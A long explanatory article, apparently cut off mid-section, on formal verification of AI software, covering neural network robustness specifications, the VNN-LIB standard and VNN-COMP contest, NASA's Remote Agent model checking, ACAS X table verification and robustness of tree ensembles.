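# Formal methods for the quality of AI software: certified robustness, neural network repair and explanations with guarantees

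## What does it mean to prove something about AI software?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and for proving or refuting that it does so. Chip designers use them routinely, and software engineers have used them to find bugs and security holes in conventional programs. Over roughly the last decade, researchers have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI). Some try to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a decision. Others change a faulty neural network so that it provably meets a requirement, or look for the input features that provably suffice for a decision. All of this work uses the same few concepts.

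AI software comes in two broad kinds. Symbolic AI holds its knowledge in units that a person can read, such as rules, plans or the branches of a decision tree. In connectionist AI, chiefly neural networks, numerical weights that training has fitted to example data determine the behaviour. Programmers customarily write an algorithm where they know one, and train a network where they have only examples of inputs and outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe this division in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* and consider it overdrawn. People want a network's output to stay the same when its input changes slightly. This requirement covers inputs that appear in no data set, so the network cannot learn it from the data alone, and somebody has to write it down, as for any other program.

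### Testing and proof

A test runs the software on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a thousand tests check at most a thousand inputs. A proof covers every input that meets a stated condition, usually infinitely many. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a February 2026 literature review by Newcomb and Ochoa, counts any rigorous mathematical method as formal verification if it reasons logically about a system's behaviour and gives guarantees about stated formal properties.

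Such a proof needs a model, a specification and a verifier. The model is the mathematical object under study. For a conventional program engineers often have to construct one, but a neural network is already a mathematical function f, which turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The specification is a condition P on the inputs together with the condition Q that the outputs must then meet:

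for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

where the arrow means "implies". The verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification or to find a counterexample, that is, an input x that satisfies P although f(x) violates Q. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The claim that none exists is much harder to check.

A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides the question. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question never proves anything false. But many useful verifiers are incomplete by design, because giving up on hard cases makes them fast. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes one from the field's annual contest, a deliberately minimal tool named SuperSimple. It searches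 for a counterexample first, then computes guaranteed limits on the network's outputs, and answers "unknown" if these limits are too loose to decide the question. In the contest, a correct verdict earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150, which shows that the field takes unsoundness more seriously than incompleteness.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Verification work usually uses ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. If W is the table of a layer's weights and b the list of its biases, the layer turns its input z into ReLU(Wz + b). Without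 the ReLUs, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

The running example has two inputs, x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 between 0 and 1, and one hidden layer with two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
y = h1 − h2 − 0.25

The network accepts if y is above 0 and rejects otherwise. Its hidden layer matches the first hidden layer of a worked example in *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023). At the input (1, 0.5), the first neuron outputs 1.5 and the second outputs 0.5, so y = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the network accepts.

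One can rewrite a network this small as a readable rule. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative here, so the first ReLU has no effect. The second ReLU creates two cases. Where x1 is at least x2, y equals 2·x2 − 0.25, and where x1 is smaller, y equals x1 + x2 − 0.25. Both cases fit into one formula, y = x2 + min(x1, x2) − 0.25, which is a small symbolic program. This approach does not scale to larger networks. The networks of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and the field's oldest benchmark, have 300 neurons each, and 300 ReLUs can be on or off in up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers therefore have to reason about many combinations at once.

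The little network also shows the limits of testing. Suppose we require it to accept every input whose two coordinates each lie within 0.38 of the point (1, 0.5). It fails this requirement, because (1, 0.12) gives y = −0.01. But the failing inputs fill only a strip 0.005 high at the bottom of a square with sides of 0.76, or about 0.7% of its area, so one hundred random tests would all pass with probability 0.52. If we reduce the distance to 0.37, the network meets the requirement. No number of passed tests could prove this, but one line of algebra does. Since x2 is at least 0.13 and x1 at least 0.63, y is at least 0.13 + 0.13 − 0.25 = 0.01.

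Even careful sampling does not prove that a property holds. SobolBox, another entrant in the 2026 contest, spreads its sample points evenly over the allowed inputs and then uses optimisation to search for the extremes of the output. Any violation it finds is real. If it finds none, it may report that the property holds, but it estimates the output range only from the points it has visited, and the true range may be wider. The tool's own description, which Ladner and colleagues reproduce, calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

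### Which properties can be written down

The table lists the main kinds of property, with an example of each for the small network. Here f(x) is the output y, d(x) is the decision (accept or reject), and ‖x − x′‖ is the largest difference between the inputs x and x′ in any one coordinate.

| Property | Formula | On the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x₀ | for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ d(x) = d(x₀) | With x₀ = (1, 0.5) and ε = 0.25: true |
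| Global robustness | for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ δ | With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2: true |
| Monotonicity in x2 | for all x, x′: x1 = x1′ and x2 ≤ x2′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′) | True: raising x2 never lowers y |
| If-then range rule | for all x: l ≤ x ≤ u ⇒ a ≤ f(x) ≤ b | "If x2 is at most 0.1, y is at most 0": true |
| Fairness | for all x, x′ that differ only in a protected input: d(x) = d(x′) | With x1 protected: false, (0, 0.2) leads to "reject" and (1, 0.2) to "accept" |
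| Safety of a controller in a loop | for all states s in S: next(s, f(s)) is in S | True or false depending on the machine under control (see below) |

Local robustness is by far the most studied property. Kwiatkowska and Zhang pair it with the maximal safe radius, the largest distance up to which the decision at a given input cannot change. For the small network at (1, 0.5), this radius is 0.375. The decision does not change at any smaller distance, but at 0.375 the input (1, 0.125) gives y = 0, which means "reject".

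The table defines global robustness as a limit on how much the output number can change between neighbouring inputs. A definition that forbade every change of decision between such inputs would fail for any network of this type that sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects, because two inputs on opposite sides of the boundary can be arbitrarily close together. Cordeiro and colleagues also mention a compromise, confidence-based robustness, which allows a change of decision only for inputs near the boundary. For example, the small network satisfies the requirement that whenever y exceeds 0.2, shifting each input by up to 0.1 never turns "accept" into "reject". This follows from the second row of the table.

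Monotonicity appears in several engineering problems in the contest. One set of networks estimates how many records a database query will return, and a larger input must produce a larger estimate. The aerospace company Collins contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, with specifications for local robustness, monotonicity and if-then rules. The best-known if-then rules belong to ACAS Xu, whose networks take the position and speed of an approaching aircraft (the intruder) as input and output one of five advisories. The system's engineers wrote the original rules. Under one of these rules, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

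The fairness formula concerns whether two individuals who differ only in, say, age or sex would get different decisions. Many debates about fairness concern acceptance rates across whole groups. A formula for those rates needs a probability distribution over applicants, which this type of specification does not contain.

For the last row, suppose that x2 is the level of liquid in a tank, between 0 and 1, that x1 stays at 1, and that the output y drives a pump so that the next level is x2 − 0.4·y. The next level is then 0.2·x2 + 0.1, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the tank never overflows or runs dry. With a stronger pump, which makes the next level x2 − y, the same network would take a level of 0.5 down to −0.25. A proof that a controller is safe therefore also needs a mathematical description of the machine, and its value depends on that description. The contest's "cersyve" benchmark,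 which has control tasks with two to six state variables, builds the machine's dynamics into the network file so that ordinary verifiers can handle the combination.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Every entry in the table requires a condition on the inputs that someone can write down. This is possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But for camera images, no known formula identifies the arrays of pixels that show a pedestrian. If engineers had one, they could program it and would hardly need to train a network. Without it, they can't formally write the condition in the specification they would like: "whenever the image shows a pedestrian, the output is 'pedestrian'".

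Cordeiro and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs that a network will receive in operation. This set is usually a tiny part of all possible inputs, nobody has defined it precisely, and there is no reason to require anything of the network outside it. The usual workaround is to approximate the manifold with small regions around known examples. Given an image that a person has labelled "pedestrian", for instance, the verifier tries to prove that the network still gives that label after any small change to the pixels. In one contest benchmark of small colour photographs, a small change is 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, a single step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

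A proof of robustness around one photograph does not cover the next photograph, or even one of the same pedestrian half a metre to the left. Robustness also does not imply that a network is accurate, since a network that answers "pedestrian" to everything is perfectly robust.

CEA-List, a French public research institute that develops verification tools, says on its page *Verification of neural networks* that the usual benchmarks are biased towards a narrow class of problems and far removed from what industrial users need. The 2026 contest partly supports this. By a count of the benchmark descriptions in Ladner and colleagues, ten of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track concern robustness around sample images. These ten and a similar benchmark for sentences contain about two thirds of the track's 3,373 verification problems. But the other benchmarks include ones for aircraft advisories,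 power grids, database software and controllers, so the criticism of narrowness applies more to the distribution of problems than to the range of applications.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, go further and hold that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees" for such systems. Missing specifications are one of their reasons, along with the size of modern networks and the ease with which people find failures in them. They would rather have guarantees of a statistical kind, built on the probability that the network errs on an input drawn at random from operation:

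error = sum over all inputs x of O(x) × [1 if the network is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

where O(x), the operational profile, is the probability that x occurs in use. This number is closer to what the operator of a vehicle wants to know. But it no longer rules out any particular failure, and it requires knowledge of the operational profile, which for an open road is about as hard to come by as a formula for the data manifold. For a rule such as the one on head-on approach, where a single violation may be a collision, the older kind of guarantee still seems the right one to ask for.

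### Changes that look like the real world

One reply to the objection keeps the sample image but replaces arbitrary pixel noise with more realistic changes. It uses a generative model, a network that produces images from a few input numbers. Suppose that G takes an image x₀ and a short code z and returns a distorted version of the image. G and the classifier f, placed one behind the other, form a single larger network, and a verifier can treat it like any other:

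for all z in a small region: class of f(G(x₀, z)) = class of x₀

A benchmark from the developers of the verifier Marabou does this for handwritten digits under shear, a slanting distortion. Researchers at Stony Brook University apply the idea to driving. Their generator takes a distance and four other numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws the view of a vehicle ahead at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to show that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This specification is about distances, which a safety engineer can discuss, and it has five inputs, whereas a specification about pixels would have thousands.

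The proof covers every picture that the generator G can produce from the allowed codes, and no others, but it does not show that these pictures match what a real camera would record. In the driving example, the distance estimate also comes from a trained network, so a learned component helps define what counts as correct.

Some researchers avoid the generator and compute the change from geometry. The MetaRoom benchmark uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to calculate how an image changes when the camera moves. The guarantee then covers physical movements, but these are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre along the line of sight. Text raises a related difficulty. The benchmark on sentences collects rewordings of a sentence, some of them from a language model, and converts each into a list of 30 numbers. The proof must cover the smallest box that contains all of these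 lists. Nearly every point in the box corresponds to no sentence, so the verifier may report a counterexample that nobody could type.

### Better languages for specifications

Cordeiro and colleagues trace another part of the problem to the languages in which people write specifications. The common standard is VNN-LIB, a text format for queries about a network, which is stored in a separate file, usually in the exchange format ONNX. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the property rather than the property itself. To prove that the small network accepts every input in some region, the user asks the verifier for an input in that region with y at most 0. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", no such input exists and the property holds. In version 1.0, users had to negate the property by hand and had no way to abbreviate the result. A robustness property that takes one line in mathematics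 took a couple of thousand lines for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes.

Version 1.0 had more serious limits. It had no official grammar, so the developers of different verifiers accepted slightly different files. It could refer to only one network with one input and one output, so it could not directly express global robustness, monotonicity or fairness, which each compare two runs. Benchmark designers worked around such limits by altering the network. In a benchmark on aircraft taxiing, where the permitted output depends on the input, they added connections that copy the input to the output. In one on power grids, they built the physical equations, including sines and cosines, into the network. The verifier then checks a different network from the one that will run in practice.

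*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a successor that December, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) set out its theory. The new version has a formal grammar and an exact definition of what each query means. A query may involve several networks, several inputs and outputs, and the values of hidden neurons. It must also state which type of number it uses. The type "real" lets the verifier calculate with exact real numbers. Computers run networks with rounded numbers, so whoever writes the query accepts that the verdict may not hold exactly for the network as it runs.

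Monotonicity of the small network in x2 now takes a few lines. After the version number and the ranges of the inputs, which are left out here, the query reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
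```

The second declaration introduces g, a copy of the first network, f. The assertions describe two inputs with equal x1, where the second input's x2 is at least as large as the first's but the first input produces the larger output. No such pair exists, so the correct answer is "unsatisfiable". Because the query marks g as a copy, a verifier can reuse its results for f when it analyses g, which Roy and colleagues expect to save a great deal of time. A similar declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, for instance before and after retraining, to check whether they still behave alike.

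Version 2.0 was adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 contest came with a version 2.0 specification, and that the verifiers could handle most of them. The grammar offers addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so the power-grid benchmark's equations would still have to go inside the network.

Proving that a whole system is safe takes more than proving a property of its neural network. Cordeiro and colleagues divide the task into a chain of proofs. First, a verifier proves a property of the network. A second proof shows that any network with this property meets a requirement stated in the user's own terms when it is joined to the code that converts real-world quantities into input numbers and output numbers back into real-world quantities. A third shows that the surrounding program is safe with any component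 that meets this requirement.

The conversion step can lead to meaningless counterexamples. If a program encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, the query that takes the least computation allows any input from 0 to 1, so a verifier may return a counterexample at 0.005, which corresponds to neither answer. Vehicle, a specification language developed by Daggitt and others, lets users describe the conversion explicitly and passes the results to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs, where they can reason about the rest of the system. Vehicle and CAISAR, a platform from CEA-List, can also link a specification to a data file, so that a few lines express robustness around every image in a collection of any size. This removes the need for thousands of lines, but the property is still robustness around samples, and whoever assembled the collection still chooses the samples.

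## How is symbolic AI software verified?

Symbolic AI avoids part of the difficulty of specifying a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The rules of a lending program refer to income and debt, and a spacecraft's plan refers to cameras and engines, so people can write specifications in the same terms. According to ter Beek, Dubslaff and Schaefer (2025), in *Formal Methods for Intersymbolic AI*, formal rigour is a key benefit of symbolic AI, but it requires modelling effort and heavy computation. Experience with rule bases, spacecraft software and collision-avoidance tables gives little support to the idea that such software is correct because people can read it.

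### Three rules for a loan

A rule base is a list of statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". For example, a rule base for small loans might have three rules that use the applicant's yearly income, existing debt and age, which come from a form that only adults can submit.

1. If income is at least 30,000, approve.
2. If debt is at least 10,000, reject.
3. If age is below 18, refer to a guardian.

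Each rule looks sensible on its own. But an applicant with an income of 40,000 and a debt of 15,000 gets both "approve" and "reject", and one with an income of 20,000 and a debt of 5,000 gets no answer at all. Rule 3 never applies, because the form excludes minors. A program can find all three faults by checking whether certain conditions have a solution. Let D be the set of possible applicants and P1, P2 and P3 the conditions of the rules:

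contradiction: some x in D satisfies both P1 and P2
uncovered case: some x in D satisfies none of P1, P2 and P3
unreachable rule: no x in D satisfies P3

A careful reader would also find these faults in three rules. In a rule base with hundreds of rules, the conclusion of one rule serves as a condition of another. Faults can then be hard to spot because they involve long chains of rules, and a conclusion may even depend on itself.

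Only some of the anomalies that such a program flags are errors. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) reproduces counts from five real expert systems (rule-based programs that imitate a specialist's judgement). Of the anomalies flagged, 20 of 24 circular dependencies were real errors, as were 33 of 75 missing rules and 14 of 73 rules that repeated the conditions of others. Overall, about two fifths of these anomalies were errors. A circular dependency can be harmless, for example, if the expert system keeps asking the user for an entry until it is valid.

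The checks also miss incorrect rules that still give every applicant exactly one answer. Suppose the lender adds "and debt is below 10,000" to rule 1, deletes rule 3 and adds a rule that rejects everyone the other two do not cover. Every applicant now gets exactly one answer, and still would if somebody had typed 100,000 instead of 10,000 throughout. To find that error, the verifier needs a separate specification, such as the lender's written policy.

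### Model checking and the Remote Agent

Many symbolic systems act over time. A planner finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and an executive carries it out, often by running several tasks at once. The tasks' steps can occur in a different order from run to run. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such tasks in more than five trillion.

Model checking deals with this by exploring every state the system can reach, where a state records the values of all variables and the position of each task. If different orders lead to the same state, the model checker needs to visit it only once. If it finds a state or a sequence of states that violates the specification, it returns the steps that led there. If it visits every state without finding a violation, the specification holds. The number of states can grow exponentially with the size of the system,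 so analysts usually check a simplified model of the program.

The best-documented case is the Remote Agent, a NASA program that controlled the space probe Deep Space 1 for a trial period in May 1999. It consisted of a planner, an executive and a component for diagnosing faults. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how a group at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker SPIN to analyse part of the executive in 1997. The group translated about 3,000 lines of LISP code into a 500-line model, which took about twelve person-weeks. SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states per model, in at most 20 seconds.

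The group checked two properties. The first is that a task must release all its locks (its exclusive claims on parts of the spacecraft's state) before it ends. The second is that tasks must eventually terminate whenever a condition they rely on stops holding. The attempt exposed five errors. One violated the first property, three violated the second, and one only made the program do some work twice.

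One of the errors concerned a process that watches for changes on board. It works in a loop:

1. Compare a counter of events with its value at the last check.
2. If the counter has not changed, wait for a signal that a new event has occurred.

If an event occurs between the two steps, its signal arrives before the process starts waiting, so the process waits for a signal that has already arrived. The group suggested making the two steps indivisible, so that no other task could run between them.

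The Remote Agent took control in flight on 17 May 1999. By the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, and then the executive stopped. Two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for an event that only the other could produce. The cause was the same gap between checking and waiting, in a different part of the executive. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had never triggered the deadlock. The flight team found the cause the same day and completed the remaining objectives on Friday with a six-hour scenario. They also wrote a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had been tested too little and the problem was very unlikely to recur.

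The Ames group then set itself a test. On Friday it received the source code without being told where the error was. One team extracted about 700 suspicious lines from the code, and a second team built a model from them. By Sunday the model checker had detected the deadlock. The trial was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some members recognised the pattern from 1997.

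The first analysis did not prevent the failure, mainly because programmers wrote the faulty code after it had ended, and formal verification covers only the version of a program that was checked. The model also covered only operations on the table of locks, with a small number of tasks, and nobody had proved that the simplifications preserved every error. The group had been asked to evaluate a technique and had neither the mandate nor the resources to check the whole executive.

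### Checking the plan instead of the planner

Planners are hard to verify because they search through very many possible action sequences. It is often easier to check each plan they produce. Menzies and Pecheur describe how Feather and Smith did this for the Remote Agent's planner. Their software loaded each plan into a database and turned the planner's constraints into queries that revealed any violation.

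A typical plan validator simulates the plan in a single pass. Starting from the initial state, it checks each action's conditions and records its effects before moving on to the next. If the plan is "switch camera on", "take picture" and "switch camera off", and taking a picture requires the camera to be on, the validator checks that the camera is on before the second action. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds.

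The validator is also a program and may contain errors. But it is small enough that one can realistically prove it correct with a theorem prover, a proof-checking program such as Agda. The statement to prove is:

for all problems p and plans s: validator accepts (p, s) ⇒ s reaches the goal of p

The proof is by induction on the length of the plan. If the validator's recorded state is correct after k actions, and the validator applies the next action's effects correctly, the state is also correct after k + 1 actions. With such a validator, nobody has to trust the planner, which could even be a neural network. However, the theorem only covers the actions as described. If the description omits that the camera needs a minute to warm up, a validated plan can still fail in space.

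### A table with 648 billion entries

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the one now on airliners. One member, ACAS Xu, uses neural networks, but the version for airliners uses a large table. For each combination of distance, speeds and previous advice, the table contains scores for the possible advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". An optimisation program computed these scores from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring entries and selects the advisory with the best score.

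Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed this table while the system was still in development. They asked when following a given advisory is certain to keep two aircraft apart, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. They could not prove that collisions never happen, because no advisory helps aircraft that are already too close.

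For an advisory to climb, let r be the horizontal distance, s the closing speed and p(t) the aircraft's lowest possible height above the intruder after t seconds, provided that the pilot obeys. For a head-on encounter, the advisory is safe if

for all t ≥ 0: |r − s·t| > 500 or p(t) > 100

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that aircraft which start in such a safe region and follow the advisory stay apart. They also derived an equivalent formula without "for all t", so that checking one table entry takes only simple arithmetic, and then checked all 648,591,384,375 entries.

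Assuming the pilot reacts after three seconds, the table's advisory failed the safety condition at about 15 billion entries (2.3%) where another advisory would have passed. With an immediate reaction, the share was 2.4%. Some of the remaining entries are also unsafe, because no advisory passes in those situations.

In one counterexample, the aircraft climbs at 50 feet per second. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher descends at the same rate, and the horizontal distance shrinks by 180 feet per second. Without any advice, the two aircraft would pass after 22 seconds, about 1,000 feet apart in altitude. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off as assumed in the model, the aircraft climbs only another 155 feet while the intruder descends 1,111 feet, and they pass with a vertical separation of about 66 feet. The advice therefore creates the danger. The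 analysts traced this behaviour largely to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

Many of the other counterexamples are less serious. The model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a moment later. The analysis also assumes perfect measurements and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and it covers only the table's entries, not the interpolated values between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) write in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that checking the implementation directly is infeasible because its core table would produce at least half a trillion cases.

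Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots and prove that, from certain regions, one pilot can avoid a collision whatever the other does. The proof still has to limit the intruder's acceleration, because no pilot can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more manoeuvrable in every respect.

### One tree is easy, a hundred are hard

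Decision trees are learned from data, like neural networks, but have a logical structure. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, and each leaf contains a decision or a score. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, such as "x1 at most 1 and x2 above 0.5". If every input may change by at most ε, the allowed inputs also form a box. The decision is robust exactly when this box does not overlap the box of any leaf with a different decision. A verifier can check this by going through the leaves, and *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the time required grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

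In practice people mostly use ensembles. Popular programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM train many trees and add up their scores. Suppose an ensemble accepts if the sum of two trees is positive. Tree A gives 2 if x1 is at most 1.1, and −1 otherwise. Tree B gives 2 if x1 is above 0.9, and −1 otherwise. At x1 = 1 the sum is 4, and the decision is robust to changes in x1 of up to 0.2. Either tree can drop to −1, but not both at once, because no number is both above 1.1 and at most 0.9, so the sum never falls below 1. Adding each tree's worst score separately would give −2, which would wrongly mean "reject".

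Adding the worst scores is sound but incomplete. It is a simple form of abstract interpretation, in which a verifier calculates with sets of values instead of single values. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes abstract interpretation more generally. To give an exact answer, the verifier has to know which leaves can occur together. One hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or 2³⁰⁰, combinations of leaves, as many as an ACAS Xu network has on-off patterns. Kantchelian and others proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time.

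Chen and colleagues turn the problem into one about graphs. Each leaf within reach becomes a point, and a line connects two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. If every two boxes in a group overlap, they all share a common input, so the verifier examines groups of fully connected leaves, one from each tree. The method can stop early and still return a guaranteed lower limit on the distance to the nearest input that changes the decision. On models from ten data sets, it was hundreds of times faster than an earlier exact method and gave tight limits for ensembles of hundreds of deep trees.

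*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) introduces VeriGB, a tool that translates a tree ensemble and the property to be verified into one large formula and passes it to a general-purpose solver. VeriGB handled models with hundreds of trees on three data sets. The evaluation showed that an ensemble's confidence in a decision is a poor guide to robustness, and that models with shallower trees tended to be more robust at similar accuracy.

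Another option is to train ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) requires that whenever two trees use the same input, their thresholds differ by more than twice the permitted change. In the example above, the gap would have to be more than 0.4 instead of 0.2. A change to any one input can then affect at most one tree, so adding the worst scores gives the exact answer, and verification takes polynomial time. This no longer works if the attacker has a total budget for changes to all inputs, because changes that affect one tree leave less of the budget for the others, and the problem becomes NP-hard again. Calzavara and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that is fast in practice. They report that verifying their ensembles is up to 100 times faster than verifying standard ones with existing tools, and that the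 accuracy is sufficient for practical use.

*CERBO* (2026) addresses the related question of recourse, which is whether a person who received an unfavourable decision could change it by changing some of the inputs. Its certifier handles XGBoost and LightGBM models of up to 1,000 trees in a median of 7.8 milliseconds per person. This figure does not apply directly to robustness, which requires that no permitted change alters the decision, but it does show that useful guarantees are feasible for ensembles of this size.

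Support vector machines have a geometric structure instead. In the simplest kind, the decision depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies, that is, on the sign of w·x + b. If each input may change by up to ε, the lowest possible value is

w·x + b − ε·(|w1| + |w2| + …)

With w = (1, 2) and b = −1.5, the value at (1, 0.5) is 0.5, and the decision stays the same for any ε below 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Curved boundaries are harder to verify because the decision depends on a sum of non-linear terms, one for each stored training example. A verifier can bound each term separately, but the terms may reach their lowest values at different inputs, so the combined bound is sound but may be too pessimistic, as with the two trees.

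### What readability is good for

Readable code helped reviewers of the Remote Agent spot the suspicious loop by eye, but they knew what to look for because a model checker had found the same pattern two years earlier. The programmers who wrote the loop had missed the problem. In ACAS X, each table entry is readable on its own, but nobody can read all 648 billion. Similarly, a person who reads a thousand trees one after another will not see which leaves can occur together.

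The clearer advantage of symbolic AI is that it can make verification less work. In Livingstone, the Remote Agent's diagnosis component, engineers describe a device in a compact modelling language, and the software reasons directly from that description. Menzies and Pecheur report that a program could translate these descriptions automatically into the language of SMV, another model checker. The executive was ordinary LISP code, and translating it by hand had taken twelve person-weeks. Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the automatic translator on a Livingstone model of a system for making rocket propellant on Mars. The model had a huge number of states, though none was more than three steps from the start, and SMV could process it in less than a minute.

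### Symbolic and neural parts together

Platzer, who helped analyse ACAS X, has called for research on "intersymbolic AI", which combines symbolic and data-driven components. Ter Beek and colleagues list as open questions what role formal methods have in such systems and whether a general methodology is possible. The answers depend largely on where the neural network is in the system.

Suppose a network reads an applicant's income from a scanned payslip and passes it to the loan rules. A proof that the rules give exactly one answer holds for every possible income, including one the network has misread. Proving the whole system correct would require a formal condition for "this image shows an income of 30,000", which is the same problem as formally defining when an image shows a pedestrian.

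Verification has better prospects if the symbolic part runs last. As one of three options, Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking each ACAS X advisory against the proved safe regions before the pilot hears it, and substituting a safe advisory if the check fails. The guarantee would then no longer depend on how the original advisory was produced, so a neural network could replace the table. It would still depend on accurate positions and speeds and on aircraft that behave as the model assumes. If no advisory passed the check, the system would have no safe substitute.

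## How is a neural network proved robust?

One line of algebra proved the small network robust around (1, 0.5) because the whole network fits into one short formula. For larger networks, verifiers need systematic calculation. Most compute limits on the values each neuron can take and, when these limits are too loose, split the problem into cases.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from an ordinary one but leads the network to a different decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel is changed to green. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) credit Szegedy and others with discovering such inputs, and Goodfellow and others with the first systematic account of how to construct them. Noise, blur or bad weather can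 have the same effect without an attacker, but the cause makes no difference to a formal analysis.

"Slightly" requires a measure of distance, and researchers use several. If an input changes from (1, 0.5) to (0.65, 0.15), these measures give:

- L∞, the largest change in any one coordinate: 0.35
- L1, the sum of the changes: 0.7
- L2, the straight-line distance: 0.495
- L0, the number of coordinates that changed: 2

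Verification work mostly uses L∞, because the inputs within a given L∞ distance form a box, which is easy to calculate with. A classifier usually outputs one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. If c is the class at the input x₀, the condition for local robustness at distance ε becomes

for all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and all classes i other than c: f_c(x) − f_i(x) > 0

where f_i is the score of class i. To prove robustness, a verifier therefore needs a lower bound above zero for each of these differences. In the small network, the output y takes the place of the difference.

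Definitions differ on whether the network must classify x₀ correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang take c to be the correct class, so a network that misclassifies x₀ is never robust there. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, only require the network to give x the same class as x₀. The choice of ε also matters. Meng and colleagues point out that robustness within a negligible distance is little evidence of real robustness, while a large distance includes inputs that a good classifier should treat differently.

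### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is a program that searches for adversarial examples. A common one, projected gradient descent, repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how the output responds to a small change in each input.
2. Move the inputs a little in the direction that lowers the output.
3. If this leaves the allowed region, return to the nearest point inside it.

At (1, 0.5), the small network's output rises twice as fast as x2 and does not change with x1, so the attack lowers x2. If each input may vary by 0.4, the attack reaches (1, 0.1), where h1 = 1.1, h2 = 0.9 and y = −0.05. This point is a counterexample, so the network is not robust at 0.4. If each input may vary by 0.35, the attack reaches (1, 0.15), where y = 0.05 and the network still accepts.

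If an attack finds no counterexample, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. For example, a network might have a single input x between 0 and 1 and the output 1 − 20·ReLU(x − 0.9). At x = 0.5 the output is 1, and small changes to x do not affect it, so an attack that starts there has no direction to follow. Yet the output is zero or negative for every x from 0.95 to 1.

Counterexamples can be harder to find in larger networks. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark containing problems with planted counterexamples that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. In the 2026 contest, one tool found counterexamples in 45 of the benchmark's problems, while SuperSimple's search found none.

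### Interval bounds

To prove that the small network accepts every input within 0.35 of (1, 0.5), a verifier must show that y stays above 0 on the square where x1 is between 0.65 and 1.35 and x2 is between 0.15 and 0.85. The true minimum of y on this square is 0.05, so the network does accept all these inputs, but some methods cannot prove it.

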